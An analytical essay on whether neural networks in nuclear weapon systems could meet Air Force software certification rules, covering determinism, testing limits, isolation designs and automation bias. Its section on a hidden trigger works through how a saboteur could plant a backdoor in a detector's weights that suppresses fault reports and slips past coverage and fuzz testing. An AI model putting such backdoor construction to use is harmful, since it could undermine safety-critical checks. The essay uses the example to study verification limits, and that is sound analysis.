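The Department of the Air Force wants all source code to be intelligible, including tool-generated code. The loops in this program are easy to follow because they only multiply, add and compare. But Herbert Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that although a trained network's weights determine the rules it follows, a person generally can't work out those rules by examining the weights. A lenient reviewer could treat the weights as constants and pass the program, while a strict reviewer could object that the manual counts data files as software.

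Tracing requirements is harder still. In a conventional program, a requirement such as "send a Safing Command if the battery is too hot" traces to one function and one comparison. In a network, thousands of weights help meet that requirement, and the same weights help meet others.

The manual also expects the requirements to be complete. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's civil nuclear regulator, argues that this is often impossible for AI. If engineers could work out the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program instead. In practice, the training data serve as the specification.

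A developer might declare the whole network to be the lowest unit, since the manual says only that the lowest unit is "typically" a function or procedure. The trace would then end at a block of 28,000 numbers, and the Safety Center would have to decide whether that was low enough.

The single-purpose rule is easier to meet. The network can produce a score, and a short conventional function can check the weapon's state and send the Safing Command. However, if that function always acts on the score, a reviewer might decide the network is directly responsible for the signal. It would then help if detecting faults were the network's only job.

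### A hidden trigger in 31 units

The manual's preferred way to show that a program has no unused code is statement coverage, which means running tests until every statement has executed. A network reaches full coverage almost immediately because its loops run in full for every input, so the result reveals very little about its behaviour.

Take one sensor reading x, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and three ReLU units:

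A = ReLU(x − 63)

B = ReLU(x − 64)

C = ReLU(x − 65)

If the next layer calculates A − 2B + C, the result is 1 when x is 64 and 0 for every other value. At 65, for instance, it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. A saboteur could repeat this pattern for ten readings and add a unit that subtracts 9 from the sum of the ten results. That unit would output 1 only when all ten readings had their chosen values, which is one combination out of 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24. The saboteur could use this output to make the detector ignore a fault.

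These 31 units are fully deterministic, and every statement that computes them runs in the first test. The manual also recommends fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual or random inputs, but a billion random inputs would have less than one chance in a million billion of setting off the trigger. An auditor might notice the pattern in this simple form, but a saboteur could spread it across many other weights.

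Whether dormant units count as unused code is a matter of judgement, because the rule concerns code and the units are mostly numbers. Dormant units would clearly violate the rule that the system performs only authorised functions. An NSCCA team has to verify compliance with that rule, and determinism helps because the same input always gives the same result. If the team can test every input once, it will know all of the network's behaviour.

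A detector with three one-byte readings has about 16.8 million possible inputs. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second could run all of them through the network in about eight minutes. The Department of the Air Force already accepts exhaustive testing for wear-levelling software, so it might accept exhaustive testing here too. With ten readings, a computer that tested a billion inputs a second would need about 38 million years, and a network that also remembered earlier readings would take even longer to test. The team would need a proof for a detector of that size.

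The team would also have to know which outputs were correct. It could check partial requirements without a complete list of correct outputs, for example that a temperature above a certain limit always produces a fault report.

### Why determinism is not enough

Adelard's report states that an AI component, like any other software, will consistently give the same output for the same input, but it still concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to provide the necessary confidence. A network's output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so passing two tests does not guarantee a correct result for an input between them. In the example above, tests at 63 and 65 would both miss the trigger at 64.

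Many of the inputs that matter in service will be new. A detector that handled ten inputs a second for 30 years would process about 9.5 billion, a negligible share of the possible combinations of ten readings. Coarse readings may repeat while nothing is happening, but a developing fault is likely to produce a combination that nobody has tested. Determinism guarantees only that the network would give the same answer if that combination occurred again.

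A deterministic network also repeats its mistakes. If hundreds of weapons carried identical detectors and a cold night affected the detectors similarly, every one might miss the same fault. Adelard warns about such common-cause failures. Training each network slightly differently might provide some diversity, but the team would have to test each version separately, and any gap in the requirements would still affect every version.

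Mistakes are also hard to correct. The fault detector in the earlier example mislabelled 300 of 10,000 recorded cases. Under paragraph 5.2.1, the team must report any errors it finds, and the developer must fix or mitigate those that affect safety. Some of the 300 might not count as errors, since a requirement could allow a certain number of wrong labels, but it would be difficult to justify allowing missed faults.

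In conventional code, an engineer can often correct an error by changing a few lines. Correcting a network usually means retraining it, and Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how this will change the behaviour of any but the simplest models. Even if the network is deterministic, retraining it can cause new errors on other inputs.

### Why determinism may not be necessary

Nuclear surety does not require certainty. The Department of the Air Force's software manual requires developers to define maximum acceptable rates for temporary and recoverable faults that affect Critical Signals. A companion manual from the Department of the Air Force (2023) sets numerical requirements for the inadvertent activation of critical functions. In principle, a developer could show that software with some random behaviour stays within such limits.

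Randomness can even reduce errors. Suppose that a randomised detector gives the wrong answer for a particular input in 10 per cent of runs, and that the runs are independent. If the program runs it five times and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least three runs are wrong. The probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. Running a deterministic detector five times would give the same answer five times. However, voting helps only with inputs that the detector usually gets right. If it were wrong in 60 per cent of runs, the majority would be wrong about 68 per cent of the time.

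A limit on the output can also make determinism unnecessary. Adelard points out that an AI component's failures may be tolerable if the rest of the system stays safe whatever the component outputs. Conventional software might cap the output, or a physical stop might prevent a valve from opening too far. A random number generator with the same limits would be equally safe, so the developer would still have to show that the network was useful.

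Like the civil tolerances, the statistical argument covers accidents but not sabotage. Randomness also makes anomalies harder to explain, because a strange answer might be either an expected error or a sign of tampering.

Suppose a saboteur doubled the error rate for one input from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The team would need to run that input about 9,000 times to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, even if it accepted a 4 per cent risk of a false alarm. Recording the random seeds would answer much of this objection, but the manual's ban on random execution in software that issues a Safing Command would still apply.

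A limit on the output is better protection against sabotage, because it holds regardless of who chose the weights.

### Keeping the network off the critical path

A developer can impose such a limit through the design of the whole weapon system. The Department of the Air Force describes three arrangements that the developer could adapt for a network, although it did not write them with AI in mind.

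Paragraph 7.3.4 suggests placing a small device between the main processor and a critical function. The processor sends the device regular "keep alive" messages, and the device deactivates all critical functions if they stop. Because the device does only one thing, it is easy to certify. The developer then has less to prove about the reliability of complicated software on the main processor, such as the operating system and drivers.

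The device would protect the weapon if a network crashed or blocked the processor, but not if the network kept running and wrongly reported no fault, because the messages would continue.

Paragraph 5.1.1.2.1 exempts software from NSATE if the navigation information it provides can only prevent a Critical Signal, particularly a launch or release, and the weapon system does not also use that information for Navigation Validation. The program office has to document its reasons.

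Under this exception, a network might compare camera images with a map and block a release if the aircraft appeared to be in the wrong place. A mistaken block would make the weapon less reliable, but not less safe. If the network failed to block a release, the weapon would be as safe as without the network, provided nobody had relaxed another safeguard.

The same reasoning could apply to a fault detector that only added Safing Commands to those from a conventional monitor. But the exception covers only navigation, so the detector would presumably still need an NSCCA.

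Attachment 2 of the manual allows the most freedom. It covers software that developers update continually, which must stay separate from nuclear critical software. The critical software sends out status information over a one-way connection and accepts no input. It must send this information automatically rather than on request, since even a request would be an input.

A network at the receiving end could use temperatures and voltages to predict which part will fail next. The independent team would review the design and the release process, and automated regression tests would run on every new version. The Safety Center should then allow regular updates without certifying each one. The developer could retrain the network every week and run it on an ordinary GPU, since variation in the last digits of its output would not affect the critical software.

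### What isolation costs

Safer arrangements let the network do less. A network behind a one-way connection can't make a weapon safe and can only inform a person, who may read the message too late. It could still affect safety indirectly, for instance if a technician left a failing part in place because the network had rated it healthy.

A network that can only block or safe the weapon can still make it unreliable. If a detector made ten decisions a second and raised a false alarm once in a million decisions, it would safe the weapon by mistake nearly once a day. According to R&D World, Laura McGill, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, describes the goal as a weapon that works when the president authorises it and never otherwise. With frequent false alarms, the weapon could not be relied on to work when authorised.

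A conventional program could check part of the network's task before anything acted on the output. For example, it could reject a report that contradicts a simple temperature limit. The check can't cover the whole task because, as Adelard observes, if conventional software could identify the correct output every time, the developer would be expected to use that software instead.

### Why advice can still do harm

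The manual still does not cover a network's advice to commanders, because a person stands between the network and any Critical Signal. However, bad advice can mislead that person.

Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have concluded that an attack was under way. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to discover the mistake.

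With a deterministic system, an officer who ran the analysis again as a check might have taken the identical answer as confirmation.

People also tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias. Lin describes a fully automated chain from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human would still make the decision, but with only the information the system provided. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that a system may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

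Adelard warns that operators may trust a system too much after it has performed well on easy cases, or ignore a real alarm after too many false ones. It suggests a more modest role for the AI: the person decides first, and the AI raises an alert if its answer differs. Determinism would help in that role because the AI's answer would stay the same when the person reran the same input to investigate the difference. The person would still need the time and knowledge to find out which answer was right.

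### What the laboratories and analysts say

Neither the weapons laboratories nor the independent analysts appear to have said publicly whether bit-exact determinism would make a network certifiable. The Air Force Safety Center's known position is the manual, which covers determinism only in conventional software and logic circuits.

Sandia has come closest to discussing certification. The presentation *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) described progress towards a certification process for trusted AI as a five-year goal. The difficulties it listed include sparse data, the need to extrapolate beyond that data, and possible adversaries, all of which a deterministic network would still face.

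Acquesta also presented a scale that Sandia developed for judging computer simulations and is adapting for machine learning. At the lowest level, analysts carry out "only deterministic analyses", without estimating how uncertain the answer is. At the highest level, which covers certification, they must estimate the uncertainty thoroughly and show that numerical errors are small. The scale does not apply to weapon software, but it suggests that Sandia's specialists would want to know how far to trust an answer as well as whether it repeats.

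Much of the laboratories' other published work on AI concerns different uses. The *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024) of NNSA, which runs the American warhead programme, focuses on faster modelling and simulation. *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*, in Sandia Lab News, reports on a meeting where managers promoted AI for engineering and faster production, and one warned that "not taking a risk is a risk". *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos, argues that AI threatens the assumptions behind current American defences and that the laboratories must become more agile. An AI tool that helps to design a part does not need certification as weapon software, although the part itself must be certified.

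The independent analysts mostly write about human control and crisis stability. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions are likely to outweigh the benefits, but supports using language models to study how conflicts escalate. Lin favours uses that leave time for human review, have clear criteria for success and can be isolated if they fail. A network behind a one-way connection meets the first and last of these conditions better than one that issues Safing Commands.

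In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams warns that safety reviews may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, or that people can test and validate them adequately. She wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct independent reviews that take AI into account. A deterministic network would make such a review easier to repeat, but reviewers would still have to deal with untested inputs.

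Analysts differ on how soon the Air Force will need an answer. Williams thinks AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that the Department of Defense is making nuclear operations a lower priority for AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it continues to explore AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.
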